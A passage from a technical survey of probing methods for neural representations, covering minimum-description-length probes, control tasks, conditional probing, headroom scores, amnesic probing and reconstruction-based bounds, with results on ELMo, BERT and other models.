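Usable information is defined by the best predictor in the family, but the predictor a system uses may be much worse. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems that both have 1 bit of usable information, although one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. The vision-language models that failed to use information in their image encoders had the same problem.

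### Counting the cost of learning

Finding the best predictor in a family may take a great many examples. Voita and Titov (2020) account for this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probability p to the true label, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is the probe's log loss. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so the total also has to include the bits it takes for him to get one.

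The online code, also called the prequential code, does this without sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a probe's architecture, its random starting weights and a training method. They divide the examples into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels in the first block without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
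4. Alice uses this probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses his identical copy to decode it.
5. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total length is

L = t₁·log₂ K + Σ (log loss on examples tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ of the probe trained on the first tᵢ),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the number of labels sent. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that using one example per block gives the original form of the code, while larger blocks save computation.

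Suppose there are 1,000 two-class labels, split into blocks that end at 10, 100 and 1,000. The first 10 labels take 10 bits. If a probe trained on them has an average loss of 0.5 bits on the next 90, those take 45 bits. If the probe trained on the first 100 has an average loss of 0.02 bits on the remaining 900, those take 18 bits, for a total of 73. With another representation, the probe might have an average loss of 1 bit after 10 labels, which is no better than chance, and 0.1 bits after 100. The total would then be 10 + 90 + 90 = 190 bits, even if both probes reached the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels.

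Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends a description of the probe's weights along with the labels. She describes each weight only as precisely as necessary, and training removes neurons that take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. With either code, the expected total can't be less than n·H(Y|Z) for n labels, so mutual information limits how much any representation can shorten the code.

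### Similar accuracies, very different code lengths

They tested both codes on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector at each of three layers. Layer 0 represents the word without its context, and the other two also use the rest of the sentence. The probe learned to predict part of speech, such as noun or verb, from about 950,000 training words. For a second task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Each cell in the table gives the result for real tags, then for random ones.

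| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 1, accuracy was 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 kilobits for the random ones. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags, but the code for them was still much longer.

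The difference probably arises because a probe has to memorise random tags one word at a time, whereas it can learn general patterns for real ones. It probably has little to do with how much information the layers contain about the tags, since a word determines its random tag, and any layer that identifies the word therefore has all the information about that tag. The pruned probes were consistent with this explanation. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons going into its last two layers of weights, and the one for random tags kept 272 and 260.

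Code length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

Voita and Titov also replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. Yet the two networks might retain the same amount of information.

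### One curve for several measures

A code's length depends on how many labels Alice has to send. To show why this matters, Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's expected log loss on new data against the number of labelled examples used to train it, and call the result a loss-data curve. Each common way to score a representation corresponds to a point on the curve or an area beneath it, if log loss is used in place of accuracy.

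| Measure | Part of the curve |
|---|---|
| Test score after training on n examples | Height at n |
| Mutual information with the label | Height the curve approaches with unlimited data and a fully flexible probe (lower means more information) |
| Description length of n labels | Area under the curve from 0 to n |
| ε sample complexity | Number of examples at which the loss first falls to ε |
| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε |

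With a restricted family of probes, the height that the curve approaches gives usable information instead of mutual information.

Whitney and colleagues proposed the last two measures. The user first chooses a tolerance, ε, which is the loss at which the task counts as solved. If L(n) is the expected loss after training on n examples, the measures are

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε,

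surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε).

The first measure counts the examples needed to solve the task. The second, surplus description length, adds up the loss above ε during learning. This sum is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels while learning, compared with starting from a predictor whose loss is ε. Surplus description length stops growing once the loss reaches ε, assuming that more data never makes the probe worse, whereas ordinary description length keeps growing as more labels arrive unless the label becomes perfectly predictable.

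### When more labels change the better representation

Their parity example, in which the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input's bits, shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose the input has 100 random bits. One representation is the label with a 10% chance of being flipped, and the other is the raw input.

With the noisy label, accuracy is 90% from the start. If the learner knows the error rate, every label takes 0.469 bits to encode. With the raw input, each labelled example is a linear equation about which bits belong to the hidden subset. If the equation follows from earlier ones, the learner can work out the label, so encoding it takes no bits. Otherwise the learner can only guess, and the label takes 1 bit. There are at most 100 independent equations, so the total never exceeds 100 bits. Slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough to find the subset.

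| Labelled examples | Accuracy, noisy label | Accuracy, raw input | Description length, noisy label (bits) | Description length, raw input (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 50% | 23 | 50 |
| 150 | 90% | 100% | 70 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100% | 469 | 100 |

With 50 examples, the noisy label scores better on both measures, and with 1,000 the raw input does. The raw input overtakes the noisy label on accuracy at about 100 examples, but on description length only at about 213, because description length still includes the bits from the early guesses.

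The two proposed measures depend on the tolerance ε but not on the number of examples available. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the noisy label never solves the task, while the raw input solves it after just over 100 examples. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the noisy label solves it immediately. This dependence is reasonable, since a user who can accept 90% accuracy has no reason to collect more labels, but the user has to choose ε in advance.

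Results also depend on the learning method. The learner here solves the equations exactly, whereas a standard neural network would probably need far more data to find a large hidden subset, and might not find it at all.

Rankings also changed in Whitney and colleagues' experiments on real data. They compared three representations of handwritten digits: raw pixels, features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and features from a variational autoencoder trained on digits. The table gives the probe's loss in nats.

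| Labelled examples | CIFAR-10 features | Pixels | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 31,936 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The autoencoder had the lowest loss with 60 examples and the highest with 31,936. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the CIFAR-10 features needed 3,395 examples, the pixels needed all 31,936, and the autoencoder features needed more than were available. With only 60 examples, the method could show only that each representation needed more than 60, which is more helpful than a ranking that more data would change. Description length had a similar problem with ELMo, where layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 examples and the longest with 474,838.

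For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as ε. The task is then possible for any representation at least as good as the raw data.

Later researchers have used the area between a learning curve and its final loss for other purposes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats it as the description length of the trained model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a rough measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Randomly shuffled pixels, for example, have high entropy but little structure to learn. These are measures of data and training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which uses the same kind of code, warns that its results depend on the learning algorithm and do not measure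 the information in a representation.

### Which predictors to allow

All these measures require choosing a probe, and researchers disagree about how to choose. The usual argument for a simple probe is that a complex one may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the representation. When a nonlinear probe recovers A from the mixed copy, for instance, the probe does the decryption, not the encoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, recommends simple probes where possible and caution when only a nonlinear one succeeds. But linear probes miss some structure that is clearly present. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that researchers should focus on which nonlinear families are principled. Two networks can do the same computation with different internal coordinates, so the paper looks for families that remain suitable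 when the coordinates change.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) take the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, where they define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter lower bound on that quantity, so researchers should use the best one they can train. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task, because a probe can learn the task only if the information is there.

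Their own theorem exposes a problem with this aim. They assume that the language model BERT gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, which would mean that its vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of BERT.

The experiments also showed how far real probes are from perfect. For part-of-speech tags in 11 languages, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's vector determines the word, so its true mutual information with the tags can't be lower than fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited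 training data. So even when they tried to use the strongest possible probe, they measured what that probe could learn from the available examples. They conclude that future work should define and measure ease of extraction.

A third approach matches the probe to the part of the model that uses the representation. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a transformer's attention heads, which assign weights to the links between words, could use grammatical structure. Their probe had the same form as an attention head, and they trained it to give high weights to the links in a sentence's syntax tree. The probability of a tree was the product of its links' weights, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

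English sentences contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees on average. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's. A more restricted probe, which had to treat both ends of a link alike, extracted at most 23 bits. An untrained network with BERT's architecture provided much less usable information, so training had made the trees easier to extract.

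These results show only what a head could extract. When the researchers used the weights from BERT's own heads, none produced a close match to a syntax tree. The model might still extract this information using several heads together, so whether it uses the information remains an open question.

The most suitable family depends on what will use the representation. A company that plans to fit a linear classifier to 1,000 labelled examples should test a linear classifier fitted to that many examples. Someone studying a network's computation has good reason to choose a family that matches the network's next component. For privacy, the strongest available probe is safest, because an attacker can choose any method. Xu and colleagues tested features trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one type of network. On three datasets, other types of network could usually extract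 more of the hidden information than that type could.

If any probe succeeds on new data, the information is present in the representation, but if the probes tested fail, another might still succeed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats decodability as a matter of degree, because the amount of data or decoder complexity needed to extract the same information may vary widely.

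### Comparing representations by what they make usable

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply the same idea to pairs of representations. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither provides usable information about the target beyond what the other provides. One way to test this is stitching, which passes the first encoder's output through a small trained map, the stitcher, and into the second model's classifier. Any increase over the second model's original loss measures usable information that its own representation provides and the first does not. The test has to be run in both directions because the full copy of the eight-bit record can replace label-only for any task that label-only supports, but label-only can't replace the full copy for a task that needs B.

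They also measure how well each representation can predict the other, using the share of variance explained in the worse direction. The result again depends on the family. If the full copy and the mixed copy store each bit as −1 or 1, a linear map between them recovers seven of the eight bits and nothing of the eighth, so their similarity is 0.875. With nonlinear maps it is 1. The linear map from the mixed copy misses A, the task label, so similarity can be high even when the most important bit is lost.

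Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers from 58 image models. Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other. Pairs of layers that could predict each other almost perfectly were also functionally similar, but many functionally similar pairs predicted each other poorly.

They also examined two popular similarity measures, CKA and RSA, which compare the geometry of representations without training a map between them. Both agreed closely with the similarity obtained when the map is limited to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, with R² values of 0.937 and 0.912. That comparison covered only simple fully connected networks, and the study included no transformers.

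Measures based on distances can miss information that a trained probe would find. Suppose an encoder stores A as 0 or 0.01 and every other bit of the record as 0 or 1. A linear probe can read A perfectly, but the closest different record always has the opposite value of A. Truong (2026) reports a practical case in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. Within a single training run, 15 statistics of a small transformer helped predict how it would respond to a brief change in its training settings. Truong then used distances between these statistics to find networks from different runs that would respond alike. The matches seemed 16.1% better than those based on loss and the size of the weights alone, but 30% of placebo tests, which shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well.

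## How can each feature be checked separately?

Researchers can train a separate probe for each property of the input and report all the scores side by side, as Plachouras and colleagues did for properties such as hue and speech rate. A single score, whether in bits or average accuracy, can't show which parts of the input an encoder lost.

### The procedure

1. Before looking at any scores, list the properties that matter. For a chest scan, these might include the patient's age, the make of the scanner and the size of each nodule.
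2. Train a probe for each property on the frozen representation. Use separate examples for training the probe, choosing its settings and scoring it.
3. Express the scores in bits for categories and in explained variance for numbers.
4. Fit the same kinds of probe to the full input, to estimate the best score that the input allows.
5. Report every score next to that best score, starting with the worst.

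For a category, the score in bits is the entropy of the property minus the probe's average log loss. For a number, the explained variance is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the property).

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean, and an R² of 1 means they are perfect. If the property has a normal distribution, the representation must carry at least ½·log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits about it, so an R² of 0.75 means at least 1 bit and an R² of 0.9375 means at least 2.

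These are the profiles of two encoders of the eight-bit record, in bits, assuming ideal probes.

| Feature | Available in the record | Noisy copy | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The noisy copy retains 94% of the record overall but only 53% of A, which matters a lot to someone who needs A. Bits are also easier to compare across features than accuracies, because guessing scores zero bits on every feature.

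If the list is long, the lowest scores will partly reflect bad luck in the test sample, so it is worth retesting those properties on new examples before concluding that the encoder lost them.

### Control labels

A good score may be due more to the probe than to the representation. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task assigns each word a fixed random tag, which the probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Voita and Titov later used the same control with code length.

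The table gives results for ELMo's first layer above its word embeddings.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on real tags, but the large network could memorise far more. On a harder task, finding the word each word depends on grammatically, a large network did slightly better with control labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the most common way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

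Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% to 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes the word itself easier to identify.

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controls but object to this one. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real language it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag, so the task may be trivial and quite unlike the real one.

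Selectivity is also a poor way to rank encoders by how much they retain. Suppose we give each of the 256 eight-bit records a random bit as its control label. A flexible probe on the full copy can memorise all of these labels, so its selectivity for A is zero. A probe on label-only can't distinguish the 128 records that share a value of A, so its accuracy on the control labels is only a little above 50% and its selectivity is about 46 points. Label-only scores much higher even though it lost seven of the eight bits. Selectivity is more useful for choosing a probe once the representation is fixed.

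### What a representation adds to a baseline

A probe may also do well because the property is obvious from something simple, such as a word's usual part of speech. Researchers therefore often train another probe on a simple baseline and subtract its score. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this subtraction can mislead when the baseline and the representation contain different information.

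For example, suppose property D has 4 bits. The baseline contains the first two bits of D, and the representation contains only the third. Together they provide 3 bits, so the representation adds 1 bit to the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's score instead gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, which makes the representation look worthless.

Conditional probing measures this addition directly:

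gain = score(baseline and representation) − score(baseline and zeros).

The zeros keep the two probes the same size. If the score is based on log loss, the gain estimates how much usable information the representation adds to the baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo, using its word embeddings, which ignore context, as the baseline. With plain subtraction, the first layer above the embeddings provided 0.20 bits about part of speech and the second provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent difference between the layers came from information the embeddings already contained. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its embeddings, plain subtraction suggested that information about part of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the part-of-speech information added by context persists into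 much later layers. For names and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend across layers.

Word counts alone can be a strong baseline for a probe. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a probe that had detected signs of test awareness in a language model's reasoning with 95.1% accuracy, and found that a classifier that only counted the words in the same sentences reached 96.5%.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

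A baseline shows how much of a score needs no special explanation, but not how much higher the score could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, combines both comparisons. The floor is the best score attainable from a declared set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best attainable from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's score becomes

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

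The share is 0 when the probe does only as well as the simple inputs and 1 when it does as well as the full input. It is negative when the probe does worse than the simple inputs, which can happen if the encoder dropped them.

We need the ceiling to measure how much of a property an encoder lost. The floor matters when we claim that the model computed something, because a representation that only copies a simple input can reach the floor.

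Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies of the same effect. Each example contained the reported effects from 32 studies and the sampling variance of each, which measures how far chance alone was likely to move the result. The true effect also varied from study to study. The input did not include the size of this variation, called heterogeneity, so the model had to infer it from how widely the reported effects were scattered.

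The probe had to predict the logarithm of the sum of the studies' ideal weights, where each weight is 1/(sampling variance + heterogeneity). The simple inputs were the sampling variances alone, and the full input added the reported effects. Garg generated the data from known distributions and so could calculate the floor and ceiling by numerical integration instead of estimating them.

The models were trained on data in which heterogeneity was usually the larger source of uncertainty, then tested on data in which sampling variance was usually larger. These are the R² results for the largest model.

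| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The new data revealed less about heterogeneity, so the ceiling fell along with the probe score, and the representation kept about the same share of what was available. The probe score alone would make the representation seem much worse. Conditional probing would also have pointed to a worse representation, since its gain with linear probes fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

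The model's own predictions got worse after the shift. Their squared error went from 1.03 to 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator that is given the heterogeneity. This comparison is harsh, because no model without that information could be expected to match the estimator. Still, the share of headroom describes what a probe can read from the representation, not how well the model uses it.

Headroom shrinks when the floor rises or the ceiling falls. The floor rises when the property hardly depends on the hidden quantity, because the simple inputs are then enough to predict the property. The ceiling falls when the data contain little information about the hidden quantity. In this experiment the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.35, so weaker evidence in the data explains most of the drop in headroom.

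The same calculation can show that very different scores reflect similar performance. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on sequencing depth (how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell) and partly on biological variation. On one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81 and sequencing depth alone gave 0.60, so scGPT recovered 57% of the headroom. On another, the probe's R² was 0.57 and depth alone gave 0.13, so scGPT recovered 52%.

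### Which claims about language models held up

Garg then re-examined four influential claims about what language models represent: the locations of places, the state of a board game, the truth of statements, and the characteristics of users. For each claim, Garg computed the floor with a classifier or regression that used only a simple description of the input, such as the letter sequences in a place name, and no language model.

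The table gives R² for places and accuracy for everything else.

| Claim | Floor | Probe | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 | Yes |
| Locations within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 | No better than spelling |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | No better than disc placement |
| Othello board as own, opponent's or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | Yes |
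| Truth, tested on a new kind of statement | 0.49–0.50 | 0.96–0.99 | Yes, in two of the transfers tested |
| User's age, gender, education and status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Cannot tell |

The spelling of place names alone explained 61% of the variance in their locations worldwide, but Llama-2's representations recovered 70% to 77% of the headroom above that floor, depending on the model's size. Within New York City, the larger model's score was inside the confidence interval for the spelling floor. Names there often contain a borough or a number, so the results don't show whether the model has a map of the city.

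In Othello, players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The floor for the board state came from a record of which player had placed each disc, ignoring flips. A linear probe that labeled discs as black or white did worse than this floor. But a linear probe that labeled them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent recovered 92% of the headroom, which is strong evidence that the network tracks the flips.

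The Othello results also show that the share of headroom a probe recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor. A nonlinear probe for black and white had an accuracy of 0.89. It recovered 72% of the headroom when the simple inputs were only the move number and the square's position, but 45% when they included who had placed each disc. Garg recommends choosing the simple inputs before seeing the probe scores, and reporting several floors if no single choice is obvious.

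For truth, the wording classifier was close to chance on most sets of statements, but it was 97% and 99% accurate on two sets that compare numbers. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on those two sets is therefore little evidence that it detects truth. Testing probes on a different kind of statement from the one they were trained on gives better evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97% accurate on statements about translations between Spanish and English, where the wording classifier was at chance. But when probes were trained on statements about cities and tested on the negations of those statements, the probe for the largest model was only 37% accurate. Both successful transfers used training sets that included opposites, such as "larger" and "smaller", which may have stopped the probes from relying on something that was only correlated with truth.

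The conversations used to test for user characteristics came from language models playing users with those characteristics. The wording made the answers obvious, leaving almost no headroom. A high score on these conversations shows that the representation retains the information, but it doesn't show whether the model formed a view of the user beyond the words.

These shares are approximate. Garg couldn't estimate the ceiling for places, truth and users, and set it to 1, which makes a positive share too low. A better text classifier might raise a floor, in which case the share is too high. A text string contains, in principle, everything the model received, so these floors measure what a classifier can learn from the string with the probe's training data, not how much information the string contains.

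### When a probe improves without new information

Comparing two probes can produce a false gain even when their inputs are chosen with care. Some vision models route information internally, for example by choosing which parts of the network process an image. A probe often predicts such a model's mistakes better when it is given these routing decisions as well as the model's confidence. Researchers commonly conclude that routing contains information about mistakes that the model's outputs lack. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) audited this claim in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*.

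Liang and colleagues kept the real confidence and routing values from six trained models but replaced the labels for right and wrong answers with random ones whose probabilities depended only on confidence. Routing could therefore add no information about the labels beyond confidence. A small neural-network probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations (51%), whereas a linear probe never showed one.

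The cause was the rule for deciding when to stop training. The software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared the probes by log loss and a similar score. Accuracy doesn't measure how good the probabilities are, so a probe can reach its best accuracy long before its best log loss. On average, the software kept the confidence-only probe from the 18th pass through the data, while selecting by log loss would have kept the 56th. For the probe with routing, it kept the 37th instead of the 42nd. The confidence-only baseline was therefore much further from its best than the probe with routing, so routing seemed to help.

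In a controlled comparison, choosing the version with the best log loss reduced the false gains from 50 out of 120 to zero. A separately written probe showed the same pattern, even when random noise replaced the routing values.

The corrected comparison missed small real effects. Liang and colleagues planted a signal of about 0.005 nats in two settings, and the comparison failed to find it in all 20 trials of each. A conditional permutation test found it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. This test repeatedly shuffles the routing values among the examples, while roughly preserving their relation to the model's outputs, and refits the probe after each shuffle. If the signal is real, the probe should predict better with the original values than with most of the shuffled ones.

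A gain without new information can also occur with perfect training and unlimited data. Let u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let a label be 1 with probability 50% when u is 0 and 73% otherwise. Logistic regression on u can do no better than ignoring it, because −1 and 1 have the same effect on the label. Adding u² as an input improves its log loss by 0.037 bits, although u already determines u². The gain is a valid measure of the extra information that this probe can use, but it is not evidence that u² contains information u lacked.

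### Relations, overlaps and missing properties

Parity-only scores zero on every feature in such a profile, although it retains 1 bit about the relation between A and B. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls information synergistic when variables provide it only together. An image encoder could similarly record whether two people are wearing the same colour without recording either colour.

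We can add important relations to the list, but there are too many to add them all. Eight bits have 255 XOR combinations, counting the single bits, and 20 bits have over a million. If we tested only pairs, we would miss an encoder that stored the XOR of three bits.

A compact code also cannot make every relation easy to read. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, considers a memory that holds N independent yes-or-no facts, from which a reader must be able to tell whether all the facts in any chosen group are true. N bits are enough to store the facts. But if the reader may look at only one stored bit per question, the memory needs roughly 2^N bits, or about a million for 20 facts. With a much smaller memory, the reader has to combine several stored bits to answer some questions, and a simple probe may fail to do this.

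Correlated properties cause the opposite error, because a profile can count the same information twice. If we add a property E to the record that agrees with A 90% of the time, label-only scores 1 bit on A and 0.53 bits on E, a total of 1.53 bits from a code that stores only 1. Similarly, if most of the camels in a set of photographs stood in deserts, an encoder that stored only the animal would seem to have kept the background too. Testing the encoder on camels in other places would reveal the error.

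For a short list, the chain rule corrects both problems. Instead of scoring each property alone, we measure what the representation Z adds for someone who already knows the properties earlier in the list:

I(F₁,…,Fₙ;Z) = I(F₁;Z) + I(F₂;Z|F₁) + … + I(Fₙ;Z|F₁,…,Fₙ₋₁).

For label-only, E now adds nothing after A. For parity-only, A scores 0, but B scores 1 bit, because someone who knows A can work out B from the stored parity. The total is correct in both cases, but how it divides between the properties depends on their order. If B came before A, A would score the 1 bit for parity-only instead. Each step is also a conditional probe whose baseline is all the earlier properties, so later probes have many inputs and must be flexible enough to find relations among them. A linear probe, for example, would still give parity-only a score of zero.

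No calculation can make up for a property missing from the list. If the list for the record contained only A, B and C, an encoder that dropped D would have a perfect profile even though it had lost half the information. People can list and label only a small part of what an image or text contains, so this limitation is serious for both.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe can show that a representation contains a property, but not that the model uses it. This limitation matters for explaining the model's behaviour, but not for claims about retention.

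Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and measuring the effect. They trained a linear probe for the property on BERT's last layer and removed the directions that the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They then passed the altered representation to the part of BERT that predicts words. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

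BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test, in which the word to predict was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removing it (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
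| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removal hurt performance, but six properties are too few to show whether the two are related in general.

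Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. The result also depends on whether the model can see the word it predicts. When they hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered word accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than removing random directions did.

As a shortcut, researchers often delete only the direction that one probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not remove the property. Suppose a representation stores the same bit twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. The model's accuracy might collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it reads, and neither result shows whether the model needs the bit.

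Jiang found the same problem in small networks trained to track a running state, such as the depth of nested brackets. After the deletion, newly fitted probes were as accurate as the original ones in every case checked. When directions were removed repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, some models that had seemed not to need the property appeared to need it. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% when the deleted directions were random. Repeated removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy of the property might remain.

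Carefully removing a feature sometimes shows that a model does not use information it represents. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes recovered three properties of a bracket sequence from the network, including its nesting depth and the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions that encoded depth had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the network's access to the open bracket severely reduced it.

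Inspecting a probe's weights cannot replace such tests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into simpler features and disabled different sets of them in the language model. The features closest to the probe's direction were often not the ones that affected the model's answers. Choosing features partly by how active they were changed the answers nearly three times as often.

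## What does reconstruction show about what was lost?

Reconstruction tests whether the whole input can be recovered, while a feature-by-feature check covers only the properties that someone thought to list. A researcher trains a decoder to rebuild the input from its representation, then compares the result with the original. If the decoder rebuilds new inputs accurately, the representation must contain the information, because the decoder has no other information about them. If it fails, the information may be missing, or the decoder may not have learned to extract it. For example, the methods for recovering prompts from hidden states had different success rates on the same states.

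A decoder can also add plausible details that the representation doesn't contain. One trained on street photographs might draw sharp, realistic windows on a building even if the encoder lost the information about the real ones. Researchers should therefore compare the reconstruction with the original, and with what a decoder could produce without the representation.

The full copy and the mixed copy both allow perfect reconstruction of the eight-bit record. With either label-only or parity-only, the best guess at the whole record is right once in 128 tries, compared with once in 256 with no code. Scoring whole records therefore detects the parity bit, which the feature-by-feature profile did not detect.

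### From error to bits

For a feature with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, reconstruction error implies a minimum number of bits. Let the feature X have variance σ², and let the decoder's estimate have mean squared error D. The continuous counterpart of entropy, called differential entropy, is ½·log₂(2πeσ²) for a normal variable. Someone who has the representation Z also knows the decoder's estimate, so the only remaining uncertainty about X is the decoder's error. No error with mean square D can have a higher differential entropy than a normal one, which has ½·log₂(2πeD). Subtracting gives

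I(X;Z) ≥ ½·log₂(σ²/D).

Since D/σ² equals 1 − R², this is the same guarantee as for a single probed property. For example, explaining 99% of the variance guarantees 3.3 bits. For several independent normal features, the total guarantee is the sum of the individual guarantees.

The formula can fail for other distributions. If we write feature A of the record as −1 or 1, a perfect reconstruction has zero error, and the formula gives infinitely many bits for a feature that has only one.

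### Why average error hides small details

Suppose an input has two independent normal features, one with variance 99 and the other with variance 1, and two encoders allow reconstructions with the same total error.

| Encoder | Error on large feature | Error on small feature | Total variance explained | Guaranteed bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the small feature | 1 | 1 | 98% | 3.31 + 0 = 3.31 |
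| Keeps both | 1.9 | 0.1 | 98% | 2.85 + 1.66 = 4.51 |

Explained variance can't distinguish these encoders, even though one has lost a feature completely. The difference is crucial if the small feature is the one needed, such as a faint shadow on a scan.

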